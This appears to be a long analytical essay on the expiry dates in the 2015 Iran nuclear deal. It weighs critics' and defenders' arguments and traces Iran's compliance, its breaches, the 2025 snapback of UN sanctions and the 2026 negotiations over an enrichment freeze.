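The legal claim is therefore right that no numerical limit on enrichment would have remained after January 2031, but it goes too far if it means that the other parties had approved whatever Iran might build. Because the claim depends entirely on the expiry date, moving that date to 2041 would have postponed the problem, and only a permanent or conditional limit would have removed it.

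### Research before the date

Kissinger and Shultz warned that Iran could improve its technology during the deal and then quickly install centrifuges at least five times as powerful as the IR-1. The Bipartisan Policy Center argued that letting Iran build and store IR-6 and IR-8 centrifuges from the end of year 8 would give it a "surge capacity" for when the first limits lapsed.

The production limits allowed Iran to make 200 machines of each type a year, so it could have had 400 IR-6s without rotors by January 2026. With rotors installed, they would have added about 2,600 SWU a year, a little more than half the output of the 5,060 IR-1s. The IR-8's output is harder to judge. Takeyh (2015), in *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) and the Military Balance*, puts its speed at about 17 times that of Iran's existing machines. If its output were also 17 times as high, 400 of them would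 have added about 6,100 SWU a year, more than all the IR-1s combined.

Takeyh also wrongly told the Senate that Iran could start installing IR-8 centrifuges in year 8. Iran could only make them without rotors and test small cascades. The confidential plan reserved production in years 11 to 13 for the older IR-2m and IR-4. The surge would have come mostly after January 2029.

The test results would have mattered more than the stored machines, because Iran would have kept the results whatever happened to the deal. The Carnegie Endowment listed among the deal's risks that, after the restrictions ended, Iran would have the same rights as any other NPT member but with capabilities it had advanced while the deal was in force.

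This claim does not depend on the expiry date. If the limits had been permanent but the research rules the same, Iran could still have left the deal with better centrifuges than it had in 2015. A later expiry date would have made the problem worse by allowing more years of testing. The remedy is to restrict the research, and Takeyh proposed limiting Iran to IR-1s for that reason. A fab cap raises the same issue, since governments could limit how many chips fabs make without restricting research on better chips.

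Netanyahu gave less weight to knowledge, comparing a country that has nuclear know-how but no plants to a racing driver without a car. He was arguing for dismantling Iran's plants, but the comparison also implies that research was less dangerous than the thousands of centrifuges the deal left in place.

### Waiting instead of cheating

The strategic claim compares breaking the deal with waiting for its limits to expire. If Iran had broken the deal in 2020, it would have needed about a year to produce enough uranium for a bomb, with inspectors visiting Natanz daily and sanctions likely to return. If it had waited until after 2031 and built the capacity it wanted, it would have needed a few days. FDD's *Assessing the Iran Deal* (2017) adds that Iran could then build any number of underground plants like Fordow. Advanced centrifuges would let it make these plants smaller and harder to find.

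Inspections would have continued, but Albright doubted they would be enough. He thought inspectors would probably detect a breakout at a large declared plant too late for anyone to stop it, and that Iran might produce enough weapons-grade uranium for its first one or two bombs before they found out.

On this comparison, a government that can wait does better by waiting. By waiting, Iran would have gained the capacity to make a bomb quickly. Building one would still have violated both the NPT and Iran's permanent promise in the JCPOA, so it would have carried the same legal and military risks in 2032 as in 2020, though others would have had less time to react.

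The claim also helps the deal's defenders. If Iran gains more by waiting than by cheating, it has a reason to respect the limits until they end. Netanyahu warned of both in a single speech, and Iran could have tried either, but the more it stood to gain by waiting, the less likely it was to cheat early.

Iran had an incentive to wait because the expiry dates were fixed and known in advance. It would have had less reason to wait if it could not tell when, or whether, the limits would end.

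### Obama's remark about breakout time

The critics' most useful quotation came from President Obama. Iran Watch's *President Obama's NPR Interview on the Iran Nuclear Framework* (2015) gives the full exchange, which was published on 7 April, three months before the parties agreed the final text. Steve Inskeep asked about enriched uranium that might still be in Iran when the deal expired. Obama answered that the stockpile would be too small to matter. He said a "more relevant fear" was that in years 13 to 15 Iran would have advanced centrifuges, and breakout times "would have shrunk almost down to zero".

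He compared this with the situation at the time, when Iran was already only two to three months from having enough material for a bomb. The deal would keep it at least a year away for well over a decade. A later president would have the same options he had and would know more about Iran's programme.

The State Department corrected the remark the same day. According to The Times of Israel's *Washington walks back ‘near-zero’ Iran breakout time comment* (2015), the acting spokesperson, Marie Harf, said that Obama had been describing a future without a deal and that his words were "a little muddled". In the exchange in Grabien's *Marie Harf*, she declined to give a breakout time for the later years because the negotiators had not settled the limits for those years, but she insisted that "it would not be zero".

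Her explanation is hard to accept. The Times of Israel pointed out that Iran was already two to three months away without a deal, so there was no reason to place the danger 13 years in the future. The transcript is also evidence against it. A few sentences later, Obama repeated that breakout times might be much shorter in years 13 and 14, but said the United States would have gained insight by then, which makes sense only if there had been a deal. In August he told NPR, in an interview reported in TheBlaze's *Obama* (2015), that breakout time might return after 15 years to what it already was, and asked why that made the agreement a bad deal.

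Harf was closer to the truth about the breakout time. The leaked plan implies about 130 days at the end of year 13. "Almost zero" would apply only after January 2031, and only if Iran had built far more capacity.

Opponents kept using the remark. John Boehner, the Republican speaker of the House, was among those who cited it, according to an NPR report carried by KCUR (2015), and Takeyh quoted it to the Senate in June. In July, a participant in a U.S. House of Representatives (2015) hearing quoted it against the finished deal but left out Obama's comparison with the existing breakout time of two to three months. The remark is good evidence that the administration expected breakout time to fall sharply. It doesn't settle whether that made the deal worse than no deal, which Obama denied.

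### Early relief and lost leverage

The bargaining claim is that Iran would receive its rewards well before the limits expired. It received most of its sanctions relief in January 2016 and was due a second round in October 2023, more than seven years before the limits on enrichment level and stockpile were due to lapse in 2031. By then, the other parties would have had few rewards left to withhold. In testimony to the Senate in July, FDD (2015) called the relief "precipitous" and said it was unconnected to any change in the behaviour that had led to the sanctions.

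Kissinger and Shultz added that Iran could break the deal with a single executive decision, whereas restoring effective sanctions would require many governments to act together, some of them under pressure from companies doing business with Iran. Takeyh concluded that later presidents might have to choose between using force and accommodating Iran.

Albright used North Korea as a warning. Ten years after signing the Agreed Framework with the United States in 1994, the country had renounced it and was building nuclear weapons, and Washington had lost its leverage. The example supports the worry about leverage but is weak evidence about sunset clauses, since North Korea did not wait for an expiry date.

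Inskeep raised the point about companies with Obama, who replied that businesses had been just as reluctant when governments first imposed the sanctions. He also said that the negotiators were designing snapback so that no single country could block it. That answer is reasonable for the first ten years, but snapback was to end before the main nuclear limits did. Once snapback ended, restoring UN sanctions would have required a new resolution that Russia or China could veto.

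The parties could have answered much of this objection without changing the expiry date of any nuclear limit. For example, they could have granted sanctions relief in stages up to 2031, or kept snapback until the last major limit ended. Permanent limits would not have answered it, because Iran could have taken the early relief and then left the deal.

### What the critics wanted instead

The idea of an end date predated the 2015 talks. FDD (2015) told a House committee in January that the United States had conceded one in the 2013 interim accord. Critics of an end date wanted either permanent limits or limits that ended only when Iran met some condition.

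Trump demanded in January 2018 that the limits have no expiry date. Others wanted Iran to give up its enrichment plants. By May 2025, an analyst at FDD (2025) was calling for any new deal to meet the standard of dismantling Iran's enrichment programme, and describing anything less as a path to nuclear weapons. Dismantlement makes the end date less important, because a country without centrifuges would have to rebuild its industry before it could expand.

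Netanyahu proposed keeping the limits until Iran stopped its aggression against its neighbours, stopped supporting terrorism and stopped threatening to destroy Israel. If the other governments would not insist on this before signing, he said, they should at least insist on it before the deal expired. Kissinger and Shultz also wanted to link nuclear restraint to political restraint, but they did not set out a test.

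None of Netanyahu's three conditions concerns enrichment, so Iran could have satisfied nuclear inspectors and still remained under the limits. He also did not say who would decide whether Iran had met the conditions. Obama rejected a related demand, that the deal require Iran to recognise Israel, saying it amounted to waiting for the regime to transform itself. He said Iran's programme had to be limited because nobody could count on such a change.

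Takeyh's proposals dealt more directly with the nuclear programme. In June 2015 he proposed replacing the sunset clause with a requirement that Iran satisfy the international community that its programme was peaceful before the limits ended. If this meant returning to the old procedure, which included a Security Council vote, any permanent member could have used its veto to keep the limits in place indefinitely.

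In August he and Eric Edelman, a former US defence official, suggested a vote instead. When the limits were about to expire, Iran and the six other governments would vote on whether to extend them for ten years, and would vote again every ten years after that. A majority of four would have been enough, so the United States, Britain, France and Germany could have extended the limits over the objections of Iran, Russia and China.

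Takeyh cited the NPT as a precedent because its members agreed to extend it indefinitely after its first 25 years. The comparison is only partly fair, since the NPT's members were deciding on obligations that most of them shared, whereas in Takeyh's plan six governments would have voted on limits that applied to Iran alone. Iran seems unlikely to have accepted a vote it was almost certain to lose.

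Takeyh thought the other powers would go along with such changes if Congress rejected the deal and sent the negotiators back. James Jeffrey, a former US ambassador to Iraq and Turkey, disagreed in a reply for the Washington Institute, although he had criticised much of Obama's Iran policy. He wrote that Congress might have serious reasons to reject the deal but should not do so expecting a better one, since Obama would have neither the enthusiasm nor the credibility to negotiate it.

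## The view that expiring limits were better than none

Defenders of the JCPOA defended its expiry dates because they thought the alternative was no limits at all. Few thought the dates were good in themselves. Robert Einhorn, who served on the American negotiating team until 2013, wrote in Brookings' *Debating the Iran nuclear deal* (2015) that longer or permanent limits on enrichment would have been preferable but were "not achievable". Goldenberg, a supporter of the deal who worked at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), said in testimony that the expiry of some limits after 10 to 15 years was perhaps the deal's greatest weakness.

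### Iran's claim to a right to enrich

Article IV of the NPT recognises an "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, as long as a member keeps its promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Iran has long held that this right includes enrichment. According to the Arms Control Association's 2015 guide, *Understanding the JCPOA*, American officials answered that the treaty does not specifically grant a right to enrich uranium or separate plutonium, and that Iran also had to accept inspections under Article III. Some critics added that a country with a record of weapons research should not be enriching at all.

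The treaty neither explicitly grants nor forbids enrichment, so both readings are defensible. Iran could also point out that Japan, Germany and Brazil enrich uranium without having nuclear weapons.

The negotiators never settled whether Iran had a right to enrich uranium. In the interim deal of November 2013, they accepted that Iran already had an enrichment programme and would keep some of it, and then bargained over its size. In the final text, they promised that Iran would enjoy its right to peaceful nuclear energy, without saying whether that right covered enrichment.

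End dates made it easier to leave open the dispute over whether Iran had a right to enrich uranium. Iran could call a temporary limit a voluntary pause in using a right it kept, while the United States could accept some enrichment without agreeing that the right existed. A permanent limit would have forced Iran to give up its claim. Richard Nephew, a former American negotiator, argued in an article for Brookings (2015) that Iran would never agree to be "a second-class NPT citizen forever" and that insisting on it would end the talks. Wendy Sherman, the lead American negotiator, later told Pazzanese (2015), in *Inside the Iran nuclear deal*, that Iran had never wanted to give up its programme and that the fundamental issue was whether other governments would accept a limited and closely inspected one.

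Nephew also argued that end dates are normal in arms control. The first START treaty between Washington and Moscow had a 15-year term, and the 2002 Moscow Treaty had a ten-year one. In a 2009 agreement with the United States, the United Arab Emirates promised not to enrich uranium, but only for 30 years. These examples show that governments rarely give up an activity forever. They give weaker support for a 15-year limit, since the Emirates accepted twice that and gave up enrichment altogether. However, the Emirates had no centrifuges to give up and got American nuclear cooperation in return.

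Nephew's other example was the Iran Sanctions Act, which Congress had renewed several times before it could expire. Congress could renew the act alone, but extending the limits in the JCPOA required Iran's consent.

### How the negotiators arrived at 10 and 15 years

The six governments' first offers to Iran had no end date. In June 2006 they proposed that Iran suspend enrichment under a long-term agreement, which the parties would review once the IAEA had confirmed that Iran had resolved all outstanding questions, had no undeclared nuclear activities and had restored international confidence. In May 2008 they offered to treat Iran like any other NPT member once that confidence had returned.

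Nephew cites these offers as proof that the Bush administration had already accepted a sunset clause. The offers show that it accepted temporary limits, but those limits would have ended when a condition was met. In November 2013, the negotiators kept the promise of equal treatment but replaced the condition with the successful completion of a final deal "for its full duration". They left the number of years to be decided later.

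American demands then ranged widely. At a hearing in July 2014, recorded in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Iran* (2014), the committee's chairman, Robert Menendez, said he wanted a deal that would give warning if Iran restarted its programme at any time in the next 20 or 30 years. The next month, according to Eurasia Review's *Reflections On Robert Einhorn’s Open Letter To Iran*, Einhorn suggested to Iran's negotiators a term of "around 15 years", after which Iran could mass-produce advanced centrifuges. The Associated Press reported in February 2015 that the United States had first sought up to 20 years and that Iran wanted less than ten.

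In March 2015, President Obama said publicly that Iran would have to freeze its sensitive work for at least ten years. Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, called the demand unacceptable. But the outline the parties announced a month later already included the final deal's main time limits, which ran from 10 to 25 years. On 23 June, three weeks before the final deal, Ali Khamenei was still saying that Iran would not accept long restrictions of 10 or 12 years.

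Iran then accepted 15 years, so its public refusals were a poor guide to what it would sign. This weakens Einhorn's claim that longer limits were out of reach. The evidence that Iran would have refused permanent limits is strong, because accepting them would have meant giving up its claim to a right. It is much less certain that Iran would have refused 18 or 20 years.

The Americans also had priorities other than duration. Ernest Moniz, the energy secretary, said in The White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Josh Earnest* (2015) that a breakout time of one year was an "absolute, unshakeable requirement", although the negotiators could trade the number of centrifuges against the size of the stockpile. He gave no comparable minimum for after the first ten years.

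### The alternative of no deal

Sherman told a Senate hearing in August 2015 that people worried about what might happen in 15 years, but that without the agreement "year 15 would begin today". Iran was already only months away from having enough uranium for a bomb, and it was building a reactor at Arak that could make plutonium for one or two bombs a year.

The comparison is fair on Iran's capacity, but it leaves out the critics' complaint about legitimacy. In 2015 Iran was under UN sanctions and a Security Council order to stop enriching, and both would have been gone by 2031 if the deal had run its course. Sherman's argument therefore also depends on the claim that the sanctions would not have lasted if Congress had rejected the deal.

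Einhorn expected the sanctions to erode over several months to a year while Iran expanded its nuclear program slowly enough to avoid provoking new ones. American law would again have required the countries that bought Iranian oil to cut their purchases by roughly 20 percent every six months or face penalties. He thought China, the largest buyer, might refuse because it would blame Washington for abandoning a workable deal. India, Japan and South Korea had cut their imports only as long as China did, so they would probably have followed its lead. Washington would then have had to punish several of the world's largest economies or let the sanctions fail.

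Secretary of State John Kerry told senators that if Iran resumed its programme without a deal, there would be no inspectors and no universal sanctions (Iran Watch, *Secretary of State John Kerry's Testimony on the Iran Nuclear Deal*, 2015). He was wrong about the inspectors, because they could still have visited declared sites under Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement, though with less access than the JCPOA gave them.

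Later events partly tested Einhorn's predictions. When the United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions, many foreign companies obeyed them over their governments' objections, so Einhorn seems to have underestimated how much pressure Washington could apply alone. But he was right that the pressure would not produce a better deal. By May 2025, Iran had instead made enough near-weapons-grade uranium for several warheads (Nephew 2025, *Is a Good Iran Deal Possible?*).

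### The duties that would remain

The administration also denied that the deal would end after 15 years. Moniz called it "a forever agreement, in a certain sense", with limits that would ease in phases if Iran earned trust but would never fall below the Additional Protocol. But the deal's enrichment limits expired on set dates, so they would have eased whether or not Iran had earned trust.

In the JCPOA, as Perkovich and colleagues observe, Iran promised never to seek nuclear weapons under any circumstances. That permanent promise went further than the NPT, because a member can withdraw from the treaty on three months' notice and is then free of its obligations. The JCPOA's ban on weapon design work also closed a gap in the NPT, which, the Arms Control Association notes, leaves room for research on explosives suitable for a nuclear weapon if the purpose is not nuclear. Iran had used that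 explanation for some of its past work, and under the JCPOA it could no longer do so.

But these promises would last only as long as the deal did. Iran had said it might stop meeting some or all of its commitments if the other parties restored sanctions.

Officials tended to overstate the permanence of inspections. In *Defending the Iran Nuclear Deal* (Sen, 2015), Jon Wolfsthal, a White House arms control official, said Iran's duty to follow the Additional Protocol was "in perpetuity". The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (Iran Deal) Implementation and Provisions* (2016) also lists it as permanent. But the deal never explicitly required Iran to bring the protocol into force. Kerry told the House that verification had "No sunset ever", according to Iran Watch, but much of the monitoring was to end on set dates, the last in 2041. He was more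 careful in the Senate, where he said some measures would last as long as Iran stayed in the NPT, Iran Watch reported.

Moniz made the more modest claim, quoted by Gant News, that restrictions on Iran would "forever" be stronger than without an agreement. This holds up better because, if Iran kept its word, the ban on design work would still apply after 2041.

### Seeing an expansion and stopping it

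Defenders expected the remaining inspections to give other governments time to act. While the IAEA was tracking centrifuge rotors, a large expansion at declared plants would be obvious. Iran would also struggle to justify one. The Arms Control Association expected the new power reactors Iran planned to buy from Russia to come with fuel for their working lives, which would reduce Iran's need to make its own.

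Einhorn treated how quickly breakout time would fall and whether Iran would then build a bomb as separate questions. He estimated that breakout time would stay near half a year until year 14 and drop to a few weeks sometime between years 15 and 20. He thought Iran might not build a bomb even then. American intelligence agencies had judged since 2007 that Iran's leaders were keeping the option open but had not decided to build a weapon, and the country had already suffered heavy sanctions and isolation for coming as close as it had.

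If Iran did decide to build a bomb, Einhorn thought a few weeks would probably be enough for the United States to intervene by force. He wanted Congress and the president to declare in advance that they would do so. He also wanted Washington to tell Iran privately which activities it would treat as such a decision, such as producing highly enriched uranium. Moniz similarly told the Senate in July 2015 that enrichment to 90 percent would set off every alarm in the world, even after 2031, and might bring sanctions or a military response.

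These warnings would have replaced the expiring limit on enrichment with an informal one. They are a reasonable answer to critics who said that Iran would be free to do anything after 2031. But if breakout time fell to days, other governments might learn of a breakout too late to stop it. The informal limit would therefore have worked best if Iran expanded slowly, which the deal did not require after year 15. It also relied on every later president being willing to go to war, and Washington could have made the same threat without any deal.

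### What the extra years could achieve

The limits also provided time in which some supporters hoped Iran's politics would change, but the negotiators put little weight on that hope. Sherman told the Senate that the agreement had never been based on an expectation that it would transform the Iranian regime. Nephew agreed with Netanyahu that ten years was probably too short for a generational change in Iran. Nephew thought the question was when inspectors could verify that Iran's programme was peaceful, which did not require trusting the government.

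Supporters of the deal had more confidence in what other governments could do before the limits expired. Einhorn expected the United States to develop better ways to detect a weapons programme and better weapons to destroy one. Inspectors would also learn how Iran's programme worked. These gains were likely, but Iran would be improving its centrifuges over the same period.

The remaining hope was to negotiate longer limits before the first set expired, but Iran needed a reason to agree. The Arms Control Association suggested in 2015 that Iran might keep to the 3.67 percent enrichment limit for longer if other countries in the region did the same. That would have addressed Iran's complaint about being singled out, but it depended on governments, such as Saudi Arabia's, that were not parties to the deal. The association also proposed turning Iran's enrichment plant into a multinational one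 and guaranteeing fuel for future reactors.

The United States could also have offered to lift more of its own sanctions in exchange for longer nuclear limits. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that the deal left in place the sanctions that kept Iran out of American markets and banks. The critics' claim that few rewards would be left to withhold therefore goes too far. But these sanctions also punished Iran for supporting terrorism and abusing human rights, so a president who wanted to make that trade would have faced strong opposition in Congress.

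### The attempts at a follow-on deal

The proposals of 2017 and 2018 contained no such offer. In October 2017, Senators Bob Corker and Tom Cotton outlined a law that would automatically restore American sanctions if Iran's breakout time fell below a year. This would have removed the expiry dates without Iran's consent, by punishing Iran for steps the JCPOA allowed. In January 2018, President Trump demanded limits without expiry dates and, according to CNAS's *How to Save the Iran Nuclear Deal* (2018), told Congress and Europe to fix the deal by May or he would end it.

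American and European diplomats then worked on a supplementary agreement without Iran. Iran would have lost the end dates and received in return only continued sanctions relief, which the other parties had already promised. In April, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, proposed a wider deal that would also cover Iran's later nuclear work, its missiles and its role in the region. Iran's president, Hassan Rouhani, rejected this, and Trump left the deal two weeks later. These talks are therefore poor evidence about whether Iran would have accepted an extension in exchange for new concessions, since nobody offered it any.

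The Biden administration planned a different order. Antony Blinken, its secretary of state, wanted the United States and Iran to return to the JCPOA first and then negotiate a "longer and stronger" agreement. This was more realistic, because it started by giving Iran back what it had lost. But once Iran had recovered its sanctions relief, it would have needed a new reward to accept more limits. The follow-on talks never began, because the two governments failed to restore the original deal.

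By then Iran also had reason to doubt that any reward would last. Sherman (2018), in *How We Got the Iran Deal*, recalls that Iranian negotiators sometimes asked her what would happen to the agreement if a Republican became president. She replied by asking what would happen if hard-liners regained power in Iran, which usually ended the discussion. She had always expected Iranian violations to be the greater danger. After 2018, that reply would not have been enough for an American negotiator asking Iran for another 10 or 15 years of limits.

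The disagreement over Article IV also outlasted the deal. In June 2026, after a war, the United States and Iran agreed to a memorandum that gave them 60 days to negotiate a new nuclear agreement. The Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026) concluded that neither sanctions nor bombing had made Iran give up what it regards as its rights under the NPT.

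## What happened to the limits from 2016 to 2026

Iran abandoned the main limits between 2019 and 2021, after the United States had left the deal and restored its sanctions. Most of the limits were due to last at least six more years. Critics and defenders of the deal had argued about what Iran would do if it complied until the limits expired, but that situation never arose. The decade still tested several of the claims each side relied on.

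### Compliance until 2019

The IAEA's quarterly reports show that Iran kept to the limits for the first three years, except that twice in 2016 it held slightly more heavy water than the 130 tonnes allowed (130.9 tonnes, then 130.1). Both times it shipped the excess abroad. In May 2018 inspectors counted 123.9 kilograms of enriched uranium, about 60 percent of the 203 kilograms allowed.

Three months before President Trump withdrew from the deal, his own director of national intelligence publicly agreed with the inspectors that Iran was complying, Acton (2026) recalls in *The Latest Iran Deal Ignores the Lessons of the Past*. Acton credits the deal's precision for this compliance. A 2003 agreement between Iran and three European governments had collapsed in under a year because the two sides disagreed about whether "suspending" enrichment also meant ceasing to make centrifuge parts. The JCPOA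 and its annexes spelled out such details over 159 pages.

Trump left the deal on 8 May 2018. The United States restored its sanctions in August and November, and in May 2019 it ended the exemptions it had given the largest buyers of Iranian oil. Iran's exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day to around half a million. France, Germany and Britain set up a company to help their firms keep trading with Iran, but it handled almost no business. Iran still stayed within the limits for another year. In May 2019 it had 174.1 kilograms of enriched uranium, which was below the ceiling.

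Defenders often cite this record, which shows that Iran would accept dated limits and that inspectors could check them. But it is little help in judging the expiry dates. Netanyahu had warned that Iran might get a bomb by keeping to the deal, and Iran's government would have complied in 2017 whether it was waiting for 2031 or had no interest in a bomb.

### Iran's steps out of the deal

On the first anniversary of the American withdrawal, Iran announced that it would reduce its compliance in stages, about 60 days apart, until the other parties made up for the lost trade. It called the steps reversible and said the deal entitled it to take them once sanctions had returned. The fifth and last step came in January 2020, when Iran said it would no longer observe any limit on its number of centrifuges, though it kept admitting inspectors for another year.

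| Limit | Scheduled end | When Iran stopped observing it | How early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpile of 300 kg of gas | January 2031 | July 2019 | 11.5 years |
| Enrichment to 3.67 percent | January 2031 | July 2019 | 11.5 years |
| Tests of IR-6 and IR-8 cascades | July 2024 | September 2019 | Nearly 5 years |
| Enrichment at Natanz only | January 2031 | November 2019 | 11 years |
| 5,060 operating IR-1s | January 2026 | January 2020 | 6 years |
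| Monitoring of centrifuge rotors | January 2036 | February 2021 | 15 years |
| Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | January 2041 | February 2021 | 20 years |

At first Iran raised enrichment only to about 4.5 percent, which is still reactor grade, and let the stockpile grow. The IAEA reported 372 kilograms of enriched uranium in November 2019, 1,021 in February 2020 and 2,443 in November 2020, which was twelve times the limit. The February stockpile was already roughly enough for one bomb if enriched further. With the original IR-1s, breakout would then have taken about four months instead of a year.

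The larger steps followed the killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a leading Iranian nuclear scientist, in November 2020. Iran's parliament responded with a law ordering the government to enrich uranium to 20 percent and end the extra inspections. Enrichment to 20 percent began in January 2021, and these inspections stopped in February. In April, days after sabotage at Natanz, Iran began enriching to 60 percent, a level no power reactor in Iran needs.

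### What 60 percent did to breakout time

According to the IAEA, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent by 13 June 2025, within a total stockpile of 9,875 kilograms. About 49 kilograms of the 60 percent material is enough for one bomb if the operator discards waste at 20 percent, so Iran had enough for nine. By the formula for separative work, the remaining enrichment for one bomb takes about 62 separative work units (SWU), which the 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges allowed under the deal could have done in five days.

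Iran could not have built up its stock of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent with its old IR-1 centrifuges. Making that much from natural uranium takes about 55,000 SWU, or 12 years of work for 5,060 IR-1s. Iran did it in a little over four years, while also producing tonnes of less enriched uranium, because it was running thousands of IR-2m, IR-4 and IR-6 machines. This supports the critics' warning about research, since Iran kept testing advanced models while the deal was in force. But Iran also learned a great deal after it dropped the limits on testing in September 2019, so the JCPOA's research rules are only partly to blame.

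In February 2023 Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that Iran needed about 12 days to produce the material for one bomb, compared with about 12 months in 2018. Obama had predicted that this breakout time would fall almost to zero in years 13 to 15 of the deal, but it did so in year 8, while the limits were still formally in place.

Diplomats tried to restore the deal in 2021 and 2022. In June 2021 the Carnegie Endowment noted that serious disagreements over core nuclear issues were still holding up the talks. The expiry dates made the problem worse because they stayed fixed while Iran was ignoring the limits. If Iran had returned to compliance in June 2021, the ten-year cap on centrifuges would have had four and a half years left. A return in late 2022 would have left about three. A clause extending the limits by the length of any breach would have preserved the full term,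 though Iran would surely have demanded the same for interrupted sanctions relief.

### The first dates to arrive

Two of the Security Council's restrictions reached their scheduled ends, though other governments tried to keep both in force. In August 2020 the United States asked the council to extend the embargo on conventional arms, which was due to lapse that October. Only the Dominican Republic voted with the United States. Russia and China voted against, and the other 11 members, including Britain, France and Germany, abstained. The embargo lapsed on schedule.

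That vote is directly relevant to the hope that governments could negotiate an extension when a limit was about to expire. Many council members disliked the idea of arms sales to Iran, but they were unwilling to change the deal for a government that had left it. The vote is therefore weak evidence of what the council would have done if the United States had still been in the deal.

On Transition Day, 18 October 2023, the UN's missile restrictions lapsed. The European Union was due to end its remaining nuclear and missile sanctions, but it kept them, as did Britain. By then the IAEA estimated Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium at about 3,800 kilograms, more than 18 times the limit, including 121.6 kilograms enriched to 60 percent. The Europeans argued that they did not have to lift sanctions on a party so far out of compliance. Iran called the decision a breach of the deal.

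Without Iran's agreement, Europe imposed a condition that Annex V had left out. European governments controlled their own sanctions and could keep them in place by declining to lift them. They could not keep the UN restrictions this way, because those ended unless the Security Council acted.

### How snapback worked

The negotiators had designed snapback so that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the return of sanctions. Under Resolution 2231, any party to the deal could notify the council of what it considered significant non-performance by another. The council then had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted, which any permanent member that wanted them back could veto. If no such resolution passed, six earlier resolutions on Iran came back into force automatically.

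The United States tried to use the procedure in August 2020, after losing the vote on the arms embargo. It argued that Resolution 2231 still listed it as a participant. Thirteen of the council's 15 members replied that a country that had left the deal could not use the deal's remedies, and the council took no action. The Biden administration later dropped the claim.

That left France, Germany and Britain as the only parties likely to use snapback. They held back for years, partly because using it would have ended any chance of restoring the deal. But snapback would expire with Resolution 2231 on 18 October 2025. Because of the 30-day wait, the last safe day to start the process was about 18 September. Once snapback expired, Russia and China could have blocked UN sanctions on Iran indefinitely, however much uranium it enriched.

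### The decision of August 2025

The three governments first offered to postpone the deadline by up to six months if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. Iran did not meet the conditions, and the three governments notified the council on 28 August.

On 19 September the council voted on whether to keep the sanctions lifted. Russia, China, Pakistan and Algeria voted in favour, nine voted against and two abstained. A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month delay, which failed by the same margin. The old resolutions took effect again at midnight GMT on 27 September. They ban arms transfers and restrict nuclear and missile trade. They also require Iran to suspend all enrichment, with no end date.

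As Obama had promised in 2015, no single country could stop snapback. But its expiry date put pressure on the Europeans as well as on Iran. If snapback had lasted until 2031, they could have kept it in reserve while diplomacy continued. With seven weeks left, they had to use it or let it expire, and once they had used it, they had little left to threaten Iran with.

### Whether Resolution 2231 ended

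Iran, Russia and China rejected the result. They argued that the Europeans had not completed the deal's procedure for settling disputes, and could not accuse Iran of failing to carry out the deal when they had withheld promised sanctions relief themselves. On 18 October 2025 they told the United Nations that Resolution 2231 had ended on schedule. In their view, no UN limits on Iran's nuclear programme remain.

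The Europeans hold that the resolution's end date no longer applied, because the resolution cancels its own ten-year termination clause if the old sanctions return. The disagreement is therefore about whether the notification of 28 August was valid, and on that the Europeans have the stronger case. Unlike the United States in 2020, they had never left the deal. They had also opened the dispute procedure in January 2020, and the resolution requires only that a participant *believe* there has been significant non-performance. The complaint about withheld relief has some merit as a matter of fairness, but the Europeans withheld it four years after Iran began exceeding the limits.

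Each government has applied its own reading. Under one reading, Iran has been subject to an open-ended ban on enrichment since September 2025, which is close to what many critics of the deal wanted in 2015. Iran and two permanent members of the UN Security Council do not recognise the ban.

A later vote suggests how enforcement works without snapback. On 9 September 2026, the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council for failing to meet its inspection obligations. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the council is unlikely to act because Russia and China opposed the decision. After a similar report in 2006, the council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear work and then imposed sanctions.

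### The strikes and the missing stockpile

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its obligations, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning, and the United States joined nine days later. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants.

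The strikes stopped enrichment at the declared sites, which no limit in the JCPOA had required. *How the MOU's Nuclear Status Quo Negates a Good Iran Deal*, from JINSA, a Washington group that favours a hard line on Iran, reports no known enrichment at any of them since. When the cap of 5,060 centrifuges reached its original end date on 16 January 2026, those sites had no working programme for it to restrain.

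They also left outsiders knowing little about Iran's nuclear program. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA and has let inspectors visit only undamaged sites, such as the Bushehr reactor. The latest stockpile figure, 440.9 kilograms, dates from 13 June 2025. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency cannot establish the stockpile's present size, composition or location. Reuters adds that in November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

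Einhorn and Moniz had relied on force as the final safeguard once the limits expired. The strikes show that the threat of force was real, and that governments might act when Iran reached 60 percent enrichment, without waiting for 90. But the Arms Control Association notes that key materials and technologies survived the 2025 strikes, and that the 2026 attacks did not fundamentally change the state of the programme. Bombing also could not account for the uranium, whereas inspectors under the JCPOA had known the size of the stockpile to a tenth of a kilogram.

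### Twenty years or five

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, while Washington and Tehran were negotiating. After a ceasefire on 8 April, American and Iranian delegations met in Islamabad, where the length of a halt to enrichment became one of the main obstacles to a deal. Axios' *U.S. asked Iran to freeze uranium enrichment for 20 years, sources say* reports that the United States proposed at least 20 years, along with other restrictions, and that Iran answered with a "single digit" number of years. Other news reports put Iran's offer at five years. The United States also wanted all highly enriched uranium removed from Iran, which offered only to dilute it under monitoring.

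Mark Dubowitz, who had objected to the JCPOA because Iran could wait for its limits to end, replied that a 20-year moratorium is itself a sunset provision. He is right, and his point applies to Trump, the president on his own side. Trump had demanded limits without expiry dates in 2018, but in 2026 his negotiators were asking for a limit with an expiry date.

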